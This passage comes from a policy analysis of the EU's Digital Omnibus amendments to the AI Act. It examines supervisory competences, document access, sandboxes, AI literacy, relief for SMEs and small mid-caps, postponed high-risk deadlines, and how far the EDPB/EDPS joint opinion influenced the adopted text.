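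The two bodies were right about the drafting, but it matters little in practice. Article 74(9) is itself binding and deals specifically with EU institutions, so a court would very probably apply it ahead of the general rule in Article 75. The adopted law also keeps deployers that are separate from the provider under their usual supervisors. If the European Parliament bought a commercial chatbot, the EDPS would supervise Parliament's use of it and the AI Office would supervise the company. The two articles would conflict only if an EU institution built a system on its own general-purpose model.

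The two bodies also worded their proposed exclusion too broadly. It covered systems "developed or used by" EU institutions. Taken literally, this would have removed a commercial chatbot from the AI Office's supervision as soon as an EU agency started to use it. Recital 31 has the same flaw. An article confirming that the EDPS supervises EU institutions as both providers and deployers would have been clearer.

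### Access to companies' documents

Article 77 of the 2024 AI Act gave fundamental rights authorities the right to obtain documents that companies keep under the Act. For example, an equality body that suspected a tool for ranking job applicants of discriminating against women could request the technical documentation directly from the tool's provider, and had only to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the Commission's proposal, it would send the request to the market surveillance authority, which would get the documents from the provider if it did not already have them.

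Sending requests through the market surveillance authority reduces the work for companies. Otherwise, a provider whose tool concerns an equality body, a data protection authority and a labour inspectorate could receive three similar requests, each with its own deadline. It can also help the authorities, because the market surveillance authority may already have the file and should know how to interpret it. The Commission's draft also broadened Article 77, which had covered only the high-risk uses in Annex III. The new wording has no such limit and includes "information" as well as documents.

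The EDPB and EDPS welcomed a single contact point in paragraphs 35 to 41, but warned that compulsory use of an intermediary could make the procedure slower. They asked the legislators to:

- limit the intermediary to passing on requests, so that it could not judge whether they were necessary or proportionate;
- protect the independence and existing powers of data protection authorities;
- require the intermediary to supply the information without undue delay;
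- explain how requests would work across borders.

The European Parliament and Council granted the second and third requests. Article 77(1) now leaves the "competences, tasks, powers and independence" of the requesting authorities intact, and paragraph 1a requires access "without undue delay". According to recital 36, authorities also keep any power they already have to demand information directly from companies.

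The Digital Omnibus on AI does not limit the market surveillance authority to passing on requests. An authority has a right to information only where access is "necessary for effectively fulfilling" its mandate, and the market surveillance authority must grant access "subject to the conditions specified in this Article". Necessity is one of those conditions, but the article does not settle who decides whether a request meets it. A market surveillance authority could therefore refuse an equality body's request because it thinks the body does not need the provider's full training records.

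The equality body could reasonably reply that, under the article, the market surveillance authority "shall" grant access, and that deciding what an investigation requires is part of an investigator's independence. The promise to respect that independence would mean little if another agency could make the decision. A court might agree and allow refusals only when a request clearly falls outside the body's mandate. But the article's wording does not prevent a refusal, and few equality bodies would want to spend a year in court over a set of documents.

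Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data protection authorities can order a company to hand over any information they need for their tasks, so a refusal under Article 77 would only inconvenience them. The joint opinion devotes a separate paragraph to protecting the Article 58 power. The missing safeguard matters more to equality bodies and other authorities that may have no comparable power.

The legislators did not add a procedure for cross-border requests either. If the ranking tool's provider is based in another country, the market surveillance authority may need help from its counterpart there. The two bodies pointed to Article 61 of the GDPR as a model. It requires an authority to answer a foreign counterpart within a month. The adopted Article 77 contains only a general duty to cooperate and give mutual assistance.

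Authorities have little documentation to request for now, because the duty to write technical documentation for high-risk systems in Annex III does not apply until December 2027. Until then, they will have to rely mainly on their own powers under other laws.

### EU-level sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, the authority and the company agree on a test plan, the authority gives guidance, and the company learns how to comply before it has many users. The 2024 Act required every country to have at least one sandbox. The Commission proposed letting the AI Office run one too, at EU level, for the systems that only the Office supervises, and expected it to open in 2028.

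The company would get answers from the authority that will later supervise it, and would not have to repeat the process in several countries. Small companies would have priority, and the legislators extended that priority to small mid-caps. But the benefit to small firms may be modest. To qualify, a company must build its product on its own or its corporate group's general-purpose model, or supply AI for a very large platform. Most start-ups build on someone else's model and would still need a national sandbox.

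The EDPB and EDPS supported an EU-level sandbox but asked for data protection authorities to have an explicit role in operating it and supervising the data processing. Article 57(10) of the 2024 Act requires national sandboxes to involve the data protection authority whenever a test uses personal data. For the EU-level sandbox, the Commission's draft required only "close cooperation with relevant competent authorities".

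Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, authorities cannot fine a company under the Act for what it does in the sandbox if it follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. If a data protection authority actively takes part and gives guidance on compliance, the company cannot be fined under the GDPR either. The company must still compensate anyone it harms, and an authority can still order it to stop.

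This gives companies a good reason to want the data protection authority involved. The authority makes a serious commitment by taking part, because it gives up its most feared sanction before it knows how the test will turn out. It therefore matters which authority takes part.

Suppose a company in Vienna tests a chatbot for patients in the EU-level sandbox, together with public hospitals in Poland and Portugal. If the company decides how and why to use the patients' data, the Austrian authority would normally lead supervision under the GDPR. If the hospitals decide and the company only works on their behalf, the Polish and Portuguese authorities are each responsible for the hospitals in their own country. In practice, the company might make those decisions for some uses of the data and act on the hospitals' behalf for others.

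If only the Austrian authority takes part and approves the company's security measures, the Polish authority may later consider them inadequate. The company would then argue that Article 57(12) rules out any GDPR fine once a data protection authority has given guidance. The Polish authority would answer that it was never involved and that another authority's advice cannot take away its powers. The EDPB and EDPS were right to want the AI Act itself to settle this.

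The legislators settled only part of this question. They amended Article 57(3a) so that references to national authorities in the chapter on sandboxes also cover the AI Office "where relevant". Together with Article 57(10), this requires the Office to involve the competent data protection authorities, as national authorities must for their own sandboxes. This grants the main request of the EDPB and EDPS.

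The European Parliament and Council left the choice of authority to an implementing act, detailed rules that the Commission will adopt under Article 58. They required these rules to cover the involvement of data protection authorities and supervision by them. An implementing act cannot change the GDPR's rules on which authority is competent, but it could require the Office to identify all the authorities concerned before a test begins and get their guidance together. That would avoid most disputes like the one between Vienna and Warsaw.

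### The roles that the EDPB requested

The two bodies proposed that the EDPB advise on EU-level sandboxes, especially when a test concerns several data protection authorities. They also wanted the EDPB to have observer status on the European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board), where national representatives coordinate their work on the AI Act.

Neither request succeeded. The adopted Article 57 does not mention the EDPB, and the legislators did not amend Article 65, which governs who attends the AI Board. The EDPB appears in the adopted law only in the recital stating that the Commission consulted it.

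The argument for the advisory role was good, since the EDPB exists to make national authorities apply the GDPR consistently and the Vienna example shows how they might disagree. But the EDPB can already advise when any data protection authority asks for an opinion on a question that affects several countries, as the Irish authority did in 2024 to clarify how the GDPR applies to AI models. A formal role would mainly have ensured that the AI Office asked for advice early.

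An observer's seat on the AI Board would have added even less. The EDPS already has one, belongs to the EDPB and provides its secretariat, so the EDPB will hear about anything important. The AI Board can also invite other bodies when a topic concerns them. Giving the EDPB a seat would hardly have been radical, though, since Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein attend as observers, according to the Future of Life Institute, which tracks how countries implement the Act.

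### Data protection authorities as market surveillance authorities

Many of these problems are smaller if a country makes its data protection authority a market surveillance authority as well. The authority can then send the AI Office a reasoned request and obtain documents under the AI Act without an intermediary. The AI Act gives the EDPS both roles for EU institutions. The EDPS (2026) told members of the European Parliament in March that many early commentators saw this as a suggestion for how countries might organise their own supervision, but that countries made different choices.

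Ireland had designated some 15 authorities to supervise AI systems by September 2025, according to Euronews (2025), and its Data Protection Commission is one of them. The Data Protection Commission also often leads GDPR cases against large technology companies, because many of them have their European headquarters in Ireland.

According to CMS, Germany's draft law instead makes the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the main market surveillance authority. A German data protection authority that wants the AI Office to investigate a chatbot will therefore normally have to go through another agency.

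Other countries were late to choose a supervisor. Denmark had not yet designated one on 6 August 2026, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that, in the negotiations on the amendments, Ireland asked the other governments to consider a German suggestion to allow more time for setting up national supervision, or a pause before the Commission took late countries to court. The adopted law includes neither the extra time nor the pause.

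Article 74(8) limits countries' choice of supervisor for AI in law enforcement, border management and justice. Even Germany must choose a data protection authority or an equally independent body for these uses. For ordinary commercial products, governments have reasons to prefer a product regulator. Most of the AI Act resembles product safety law, and the EDPS named the scope of "the market" as the most important reason for the different choices. Despite its expertise in personal data, a data protection authority may know little about testing machines for safety.

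### A chatbot that leaks health data

Suppose an American company with its European headquarters in Dublin offers a chatbot built on its own model. Several users in Portugal report that it has shown them details of other people's illnesses. Data protection law is the obvious starting point because the suspected offence is a failure to protect health data. The AI Act sets few duties for ordinary chatbots, and none is mainly about keeping users' conversations confidential.

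The GDPR case would probably proceed as follows:

1. A user complains to the Portuguese data protection authority, which informs the Irish one. The Irish authority normally leads because the company has its headquarters in Dublin.
2. If the leak substantially affects only people in Portugal, the Portuguese authority can offer to handle the case itself. The Irish authority has three weeks to decide whether to take it over.
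3. If people need protection at once, the Portuguese authority can order the company to stop the processing in Portugal for up to three months.
4. If the Irish authority leads, it investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and cannot agree, the EDPB decides.
5. The responsible authority can then order changes, ban the processing or impose a fine.

None of these steps needs the AI Office's permission. Such cases can move quickly. In March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data. OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so the authority could act without waiting for a lead authority elsewhere.

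The Portuguese market surveillance authority can meanwhile check whether the company has also broken the AI Act, for example by failing to tell users that they are talking to an AI. It cannot enforce that duty itself, so it has to send the AI Office a reasoned request through Portugal's single point of contact and wait up to four months for a reply. The AI Office can also start earlier, on its own initiative or after a user's complaint. It must notify the Portuguese authority before taking the chatbot off the Portuguese market.

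Small changes to the facts can change who is responsible:

| Situation | Supervisor under the AI Act | Supervisor under data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| The company offers the chatbot directly to the public | AI Office | Irish authority leads, unless the Portuguese one handles a local case |
| A public hospital in Portugal uses it for patients | AI Office for the company, Portuguese authority for the hospital | Portuguese authority for the hospital |
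| The chatbot is a medical device under Annex I | National authorities | As in the first two cases |
| A Portuguese firm builds its own chatbot on the American company's model | Portuguese authority for the chatbot, AI Office for the model | Portuguese authority for the firm |
| The European Parliament uses the chatbot for its staff | AI Office for the company, EDPS for Parliament | EDPS for Parliament |

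The two investigations can run at the same time, and the AI Act does not require either to wait for the other. But the AI Office should not decide on its own whether the company has broken the GDPR. In a 2023 case about Meta, which the EDPB and EDPS cite, the Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may consider GDPR compliance only in cooperation with the data protection authorities, and may not depart from their decisions. The ruling rests on the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties. That duty also binds the Commission, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the same limits should apply to it.

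## AI literacy, smaller companies and later deadlines

The Commission also wanted to change how much companies must do under the AI Act and when they must start. The legislators kept an AI literacy duty, but a weaker one than in the 2024 text. They extended the relief for small firms much as the Commission had proposed, and set fixed dates for the high-risk rules.

### Who is responsible for AI literacy

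The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its benefits, risks and possible harm. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers every AI system, whatever its level of risk.

| Text | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as best they can, a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI for them |
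| Proposal | Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to take such measures |
| Adopted law | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy among the same people, without guaranteeing anyone's level |
| Adopted law | Commission and member states | Support and facilitate these efforts, especially for SMEs |

Under the proposal, no company could have broken Article 4, because the article would no longer have required anything of companies.

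The Commission argued that a uniform AI literacy duty does not suit every company and particularly burdens small ones. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements and a bank that uses AI to assess loans are both deployers. The 2024 text already required companies to consider what their staff know and how they use AI, so the bakery could have complied with little effort. But the Act does not define a "sufficient" level of AI literacy, so a worried owner might have paid for an unnecessary course.

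More than half of the package's expected savings were to come from this change. Companies could save money from it only by training people less or keeping fewer records, so part of the savings would have meant lower AI literacy.

In paragraphs 42 to 46 of the joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS reply that trained staff are better able to protect people's rights, and that merely encouraging companies to train them would defeat the purpose of Article 4. They say the Commission and regulators could publish guidance if companies are unsure what to do, and that legislators could add a duty for governments to promote literacy to the existing duty if they want one.

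The two bodies offer no evidence that Article 4 improved anyone's understanding of AI in its first year. The Commission's reasoning, which survives in recital 8 of the adopted law, is also weak. The Commission treats literacy as a priority regardless of legal duties, but does not explain why a company that neglected it when the law required it would take it up voluntarily. Guidance was the better answer to the Commission's concern, because it reduces the uncertainty without removing the duty.

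Even DIGITALEUROPE, a large trade association of technology companies, did not ask for the AI literacy duty to be removed. Its position paper, *AI omnibus* (2026), describes Article 4 as an "obligation of means", which requires reasonable steps but no measurable result. The association said many companies had already organised training. It wanted enforcement to wait for the high-risk rules, and feared that official encouragement would lead to a stream of uncoordinated guidance from Brussels and national governments. Technology companies can arrange training more easily than a bakery can, so their experience does not show that the burden on small firms was light.

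The adopted Article 4 places duties on both companies and governments, as the EDPB and EDPS had suggested, but weakens the duty on companies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces the "support" wording to Parliament's position of March 2026. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

If the 2024 duty required only reasonable effort, the change makes little practical difference. An authority can still fault a company for taking no suitable measures, but can no longer easily fault it because its staff know too little.

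Suppose an employer's recruiters use a bought tool to rank job applications, while the rest of the office uses a general chatbot. The employer now has to:

- identify who uses each system, including agency staff and contractors who do so on its behalf;
- consider what these people already know and whom the system affects;
- choose measures to suit.

The recruiters should learn what the ranking is based on, how it can go wrong and when not to follow it. A page of advice on confidential data and invented facts may be enough for the chatbot. The employer does not have to set an exam or prove that every recruiter understood the training. Article 4 does not require records either, but an employer that keeps none will struggle to show an inspector what it did.

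From December 2027, Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems, including the ranking tool, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This rule is stricter than the general duty in Article 4, which the Commission's proposal would have removed months before Article 26 applied. That gap is a good reason to keep Article 4, though the joint opinion does not mention it.

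The penalty for breaching Article 4, the AI literacy duty, depends on who supervises the company. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 4, so each country chooses its own penalty. But under the new Article 75c, the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision. A company that builds a chatbot on its own model could therefore be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, while an employer supervised by a national authority might get a warning.

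### Relief for companies that are no longer small

An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The legislators added both categories to Article 3 by referring to existing Commission recommendations.

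| Relief | 2024 Act | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Quality management in proportion to company size | All providers | All providers, with SMEs and small mid-caps given as examples |
| Simplified version of some parts of quality management | Microenterprises (fewer than ten staff) | SMEs without partner or linked companies |
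| Lower of the two maximum fines | SMEs | SMEs, and small mid-caps except for banned practices |

The maximum fine for breaking most of the high-risk rules is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the lower figure now applies, so the maximum for one with a turnover of €100 million has fallen from €15 million to €3 million. If the same company used a banned practice, it could still be fined up to €35 million, because the European Parliament and Council left those fines out of the new rule.

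The EDPB and EDPS objected in paragraphs 22 to 24 that a company's size, especially its headcount, may be a poor guide to the harm its AI can do, because AI systems are scalable and autonomous. For example, eight people could build a tool that ranks job applicants and sell it to 500 employers with 200 applicants each, affecting 100,000 people's chances of a job. An industrial group with 20,000 staff that built a similar tool for its own 5,000 applicants would affect a twentieth as many people but get no relief. Turnover is not much better as a measure, since a cheap program can reach many people without earning much.

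The argument for lighter duties is based on the cost of compliance, not the risk of harm. Technical documentation takes about as long to write for a product with ten customers as for one with a thousand, and a large firm can spread the expense over more sales. If small firms leave the market because of this expense, employers will have fewer tools to choose from, and the remaining ones will not necessarily be safer. The Commission also wanted to avoid penalising growth, since a company could lose its relief by hiring a few more people. Extending the relief to small mid-caps mostly moves this problem to companies near the 750-employee limit.

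Most of the relief concerns how a provider demonstrates compliance. The eight-person firm still has to meet the same requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight, and Article 17 requires the rigour needed to comply with them. The EDPB and EDPS described the change as simplifying obligations "relating to product safety", which makes it sound more drastic than it is.

The concern is still reasonable, because authorities use the documentation to check whether a system is safe. A short form could omit a test result that would have revealed a problem, so the Commission needs to design it carefully. Conformity assessment bodies, the outside testers, must accept the form. A lower maximum fine also reduces a company's financial risk if it breaks the rules.

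The two bodies expressed concern but proposed no alternative to company size. The obvious one is the number of people a system affects, and the EU already uses user numbers to identify very large online platforms. This number is a better guide than company size to which systems an authority should inspect first. But a provider has to write its documentation before it knows how many customers it will have, so company size is a defensible basis for simplifying paperwork.

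The objection had little effect on the text. According to Cuatrecasas, the extension to small mid-caps came through the negotiations substantially unchanged.

### From a movable date to fixed dates

Under the proposal, the Commission would have decided when enough standards, guidance and other support were available. The high-risk rules would have started six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. Without a decision, they would have started on the final dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

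For example, if the decision had come on 1 March 2027, the rules for recruitment tools would have applied from 1 September 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when those rules applied, because the final date would have come first.

It makes sense not to enforce rules before companies have the means to follow them. But they would have had to plan without knowing the date, and might then have had only six months' notice. In paragraph 50, the EDPB and EDPS asked for an assessment of whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty. DIGITALEUROPE, which strongly supported a delay, also disliked making the dates depend on a Commission assessment. It argued that companies typically need at least twelve months to build a new standard into their products and procedures.

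Parliament and the Council both rejected the mechanism and kept only the Commission's final dates. Rules for Annex III systems now start sixteen months later than the 2024 Act provided, and rules for Annex I systems twelve months later. The disadvantage of fixed dates is that the rules will start on those dates even if the support is ready earlier or is still not ready.

The two bodies were also worried about people's rights during the delay, but gave no examples. The GDPR, discrimination law and the AI Act's bans still protect someone who applies for a job in early 2027, and companies may already use sensitive data to test for bias. But the Act does not yet require the provider of a tool that ranks applicants to document how it works, test its accuracy or design it for human oversight. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can go to court, but may have less evidence than the high-risk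 rules would have produced.

The two bodies called for the shortest possible delay, addressing the Commission in particular. The legislators wrote in recital 40 that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time", which sets no deadline.

Some people who think the Act demands too much also criticise the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The extra time is useful if the standards organisations finish their work before the delay ends.

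### The missing standards in late 2026

Providers can rely on a harmonised standard only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman.

The European Parliamentary Research Service reported that by 21 October 2026 only EN 18286, the standard on quality management, had reached that stage. It covers a provider's internal procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining its systems. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. That was almost three and a half years after the Commission's request.

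EN 18286 has had little effect so far, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". It helps providers comply with Article 17, on quality management, but the standards for other critical areas, such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging, were still in development in October. The provider of a ranking tool can use EN 18286 to organise its testing, but still has to work out what level of accuracy the law expects.

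If companies need twelve months to prepare, the standards for Annex III systems had to take effect by 2 December 2026. In October, most were far from ready. The standards for Annex I systems have until August 2027, which is more realistic. The twelve-month figure comes from an association that wanted more time for its members, and companies can start preparing from drafts. Even so, many providers of Annex III systems will probably have to rush to finish preparing.

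As a fallback to harmonised standards, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act. These are its own technical rules, and they have a similar legal effect. DIGITALEUROPE wants to delete the article because it thinks a parallel route would undermine investment in standards. The legislators were wise to keep it, because fixed dates are approaching and most of the standards are missing. Standards are voluntary, so providers can also comply without using them or the common specifications.

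On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the way standards organisations develop AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for fundamental rights because whoever writes a standard on accuracy or bias helps decide how many mistakes are acceptable. Opening up the process may take time, but a standard that few outsiders could examine would be a poor basis for protecting rights.

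### The transparency duties that could have started earlier

In paragraph 51, the EDPB and EDPS invited the legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, "e.g. on transparency". The passage concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for high-risk systems. The two bodies named no articles, but two kinds of duty fit the description.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that explain a system's capabilities, accuracy and limits. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. An employer that uses a tool to rank job applicants, for example, would have to inform them.

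The employer's duty could easily have started in August 2026, since it requires only a sentence in the job advertisement and no technical standard. The provider's duty is harder to separate from the rest, because a provider cannot state how accurate its tool is until it has tested it properly, and the standards are supposed to help with that testing.

Keeping even the simple duty would have required some drafting. It applies only to high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines, and the legislators postponed that article too. They would have had to let Article 6 apply early for this purpose. That was feasible, and applicants would have learned sixteen months sooner that software was ranking them, but the legislators postponed all the duties in these sections together.

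Article 50(2), in Chapter IV, requires providers of generative AI to mark its output as artificial in a machine-readable way. This requirement applies whether or not the system is high-risk, and the joint opinion does not discuss it.

The duty to mark AI-generated content has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems released on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026. The Commission had proposed giving them six extra months and the Council agreed, but Parliament wanted three, and they settled on four. An image generator released in June 2026 must therefore mark its pictures now, although the high-risk rules for a ranking tool are still a year away.

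### Systems already on the market

The delay has a lasting effect because, under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's bans apply regardless. For Annex III systems, the adopted law moves that date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Suppose a software company first sells a CV-screening system in November 2027, a few weeks before the high-risk rules start.

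| What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The company sells the first copy in November 2027 | The high-risk rules do not apply yet |
| It still sells the same version in 2029, including to new customers | The system remains exempt |
| It redesigns the system later in 2029, replacing keyword scores with a language model that evaluates whole CVs | The redesigned system must meet all the high-risk rules, including a conformity assessment |
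| It intends the old, unchanged version for use by a public authority | The company and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 |

If the company offers the redesigned version to a public authority, it cannot wait until August 2030 to comply, because the redesign ended the exemption and the 2030 deadline applies only to unchanged systems. The legislators did not move that deadline when they postponed the rules, so for Annex III systems the extra time for public authorities fell from four years to two years and eight months.

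A competitor that first sells a similar system in January 2028 has to comply from the start. Two applicants in 2029 could therefore have different protection depending on which program each employer bought. The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers as well as providers, so an employer with the older system would not have to tell applicants about it under Article 26 either. Read literally, Article 111(2) would also lift the literacy duty for such systems. The legislators can hardly have intended that, since Article 4 has applied since 2025.

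The second row of the table depends on recital 39, under which the exemption covers every copy of the same "type and model" once the company has lawfully sold one. Article 111(2) refers only to systems "placed on the market", and EU product law normally applies that phrase to each individual unit. On that reading, a copy sold in 2029 would be a new product and have to comply. DIGITALEUROPE had asked the legislators to move the explanation into the article for this reason, but they left it in the recital. A court would probably follow the recital, because the idea of an individual unit makes little sense for downloaded software, but the company cannot be certain.

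The word "significant" will probably cause more disputes. Most updates fall somewhere between correcting a spelling mistake in the menu, which is clearly not a significant change to the design, and replacing the scoring method, which clearly is. The exemption also gives the company a reason to avoid improvements that would bring the whole system under the high-risk rules, such as a scoring method that treats applicants more fairly.

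There is a good argument for some exemption. A company that sold its product legally in 2025 could not have designed it to meet standards that did not yet exist, and without an exemption employers might have to stop using working software immediately. The argument is weaker for a product that first goes on sale in November 2027, more than three years after the Act became law. A deadline for all older systems, like the one for public authorities, would have given companies time to adapt without exempting unchanged products indefinitely.

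In *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, their advice on the original draft of the AI Act, the EDPB and EDPS had already objected to exempting systems on the market. They recalled this objection in paragraph 50 of the 2026 opinion, after warning that the later cut-off would exempt more systems. That warning is their best argument against the delay, because it concerns harm that could continue after December 2027. The number of exempt systems should shrink as customers demand newer software, but simple tools that nobody needs to redesign could stay in use for many years.

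## What the Council and Parliament took from the opinion

The Council and Parliament adopted about a quarter of the joint opinion's recommendations in full and another third in part. Only one of these changes can be traced to the opinion with much confidence, because governments were already pressing for several of them.

### Eight months of negotiation

The legislators worked quickly because the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The cover page of the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025) shows that fourteen governments had sent written comments by 5 December 2025. A second round of comments closed on 18 December. Cyprus took over the Council's rotating presidency in January, which made it responsible for drafting compromises between governments. The Austrian parliament's document register dates Cyprus's first compromise text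 to 22 January, two days after the EDPB and EDPS adopted their opinion. A second text followed in mid-February and a third in early March.

The later stages were:

- **13 March:** The Council agreed its negotiating position. It kept most of the proposal but set fixed dates for the high-risk rules and restored both registration and strict necessity. It also added a ban on AI-generated intimate images made without consent, on which the joint opinion had not commented.
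- **18 March:** Parliament's committees for the internal market and civil liberties adopted a joint report. Arba Kokalari from Sweden and Michael McNamara from Ireland led the work.
- **26 March:** The full Parliament adopted its position, so negotiations with the Council could begin.
- **7 May:** The negotiators reached a provisional deal, after what SCL describes as a failure to agree in April. National ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.
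- **16 June:** Parliament approved the text.
- **29 June:** The Council adopted it.
- **8 July:** The two institutions signed the regulation.
- **24 July:** The Official Journal published it, and it entered into force three days later.

The package entered into force only six days before the original deadline. In February, Finland had opposed adding new bans because they could delay it.

The Council and Parliament had settled most of the points that concerned the EDPB and EDPS before negotiating with each other. Niestadt (2026), in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, shows that the Council and Parliament's committees agreed on fixed dates and simplified registration. They differed on AI literacy, where the committees wanted to keep a duty on companies, and on AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position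 to streamline rules on AI* (2026), the committees wanted lighter AI Act duties for such products, while the Council wanted the Commission to issue guidance. The adopted law amends the EU's machinery regulation, which the Commission had not proposed to change.

### The recommendations and their outcomes

| What the EDPB and EDPS asked for | What the legislators adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict necessity for all use of sensitive data in bias testing | Strict necessity for everyone | Accepted |
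| Only the kinds of bias that the 2024 Act covered | The same list of harms | Accepted |
| Outside the high-risk category, only where the effects of bias are sufficiently serious | No such threshold | Refused |
| Examples of ordinary systems that justify using sensitive data | One example, in a recital | Partly accepted |
| Clarity on whether bias testing is a duty or a permission | A statement that the new permission creates no duty | Accepted |
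| Data protection authorities as main supervisors of this use of data | Nothing in the new article | Refused |
| Continued registration of self-exempted systems | Registration without the provider's reasons or the list of countries | Partly accepted |
| A clearer definition of the models that trigger the AI Office's exclusive powers | Clearer rules for corporate groups, less clarity on modified models | Partly accepted |
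| Close coordination between the AI Office and data protection authorities | Consultation of the authorities involved, "where appropriate" | Partly accepted |
| Exclusion of EU institutions' systems from the AI Office's powers, in Article 75 itself | Exclusion in a recital only | Refused |
| An explicit role for data protection authorities in EU-level sandboxes, with clear competence | A role, but later Commission rules will settle the details | Partly accepted |
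| An advisory role for the EDPB in those sandboxes and an observer's seat on the AI Board | Neither | Refused |
| Protection of authorities' independence and powers, and prompt access to documents | Both, in Article 77 | Accepted |
| Market surveillance authorities that only pass on requests for documents | No such limit | Refused |
| A procedure for cross-border requests | A general duty to cooperate | Refused |
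| Continued AI literacy duty for companies | A weaker duty | Partly accepted |
| A check on whether a movable start date undermines legal certainty | Fixed dates | Accepted |
| The shortest possible delay to the high-risk rules | The latest dates the Commission had proposed | Refused |
| Consideration of the original start date for some duties, such as transparency | The same delay for all duties in these sections | Refused |

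The rows differ greatly in importance. Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation*, a summary for lawyers, highlights strict necessity, registration and AI literacy. The EDPB and EDPS did well on these three, as the legislators adopted the first and kept weaker versions of the other two. They did worst on requests that would have given data protection authorities or the EDPB a new role in the AI Act.

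The legislators were also much readier to restore provisions from the 2024 Act than to add new ones. Strict necessity, the list of biases, registration and the literacy duty were all in that Act, while the seriousness threshold, the EDPB's two roles and the cross-border procedure were new. If the Council and Parliament simply disliked reopening a two-year-old compromise, they would have made much the same choices without any advice.

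### How far the opinion caused these outcomes

Recital 47 of the adopted law mentions the joint opinion, but only to record that the consultation took place. In the note on its first draft, the Presidency calls it a "standard recital". The legislators would have included it even if they had rejected every recommendation.

The clearest sign of influence is the example in recital 9 about tools that score applications for permits and licences. Its history runs through three documents:

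1. In paragraph 14 of the joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS asked for a recital with examples of ordinary systems "that could adversely affect individuals based on protected characteristics".
2. In comments due on 26 February, which the Council of the EU compiled, Ireland, the Netherlands and Belgium repeated the request and cited the opinion. The second compromise text predicted only that organisations would need the permission less often for ordinary systems. Ireland replied that this gave no adequate guidance on when they could use it.
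3. On 6 March, the Presidency announced that it was adding such examples. Its note, the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026), describes them in the same words as paragraph 14.

This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since the wording matches and all three governments named their source. The final text also omits the prediction that Ireland criticised. But the effect was small, because the example appears only in a recital.

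The opinion probably also helped to restore strict necessity. The Presidency's note of 23 January on its first compromise text (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2026) described the changes to Article 4a as "aligned with the opinion of EDPS/EDPB". This does not establish that the opinion prompted them. The draft changed more than a dozen articles, and the Presidency can hardly have written all of it in the two days after the opinion appeared. It may have already chosen the stricter standard and then welcomed the opinion's support. Because this was the first compromise text, there is no earlier one that could settle the question.

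Governments would probably have insisted on strict necessity even without the opinion. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes a Council document of 11 February in which only Sweden supported the Commission's Article 4a without reservation. Several governments found even the stricter January text too loose. Portugal wanted organisations to consult their data protection authority each time they used the exception, and Latvia wanted stronger security. These comments came after the opinion, though, so it may have encouraged some governments.

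Sweden preferred plain necessity, arguing that the other safeguards were already extensive and that undetected bias could do people more harm than the use of their data. France objected to the list of biases because it thought the list would stop companies from correcting problems before they became serious, but neither government persuaded the others.

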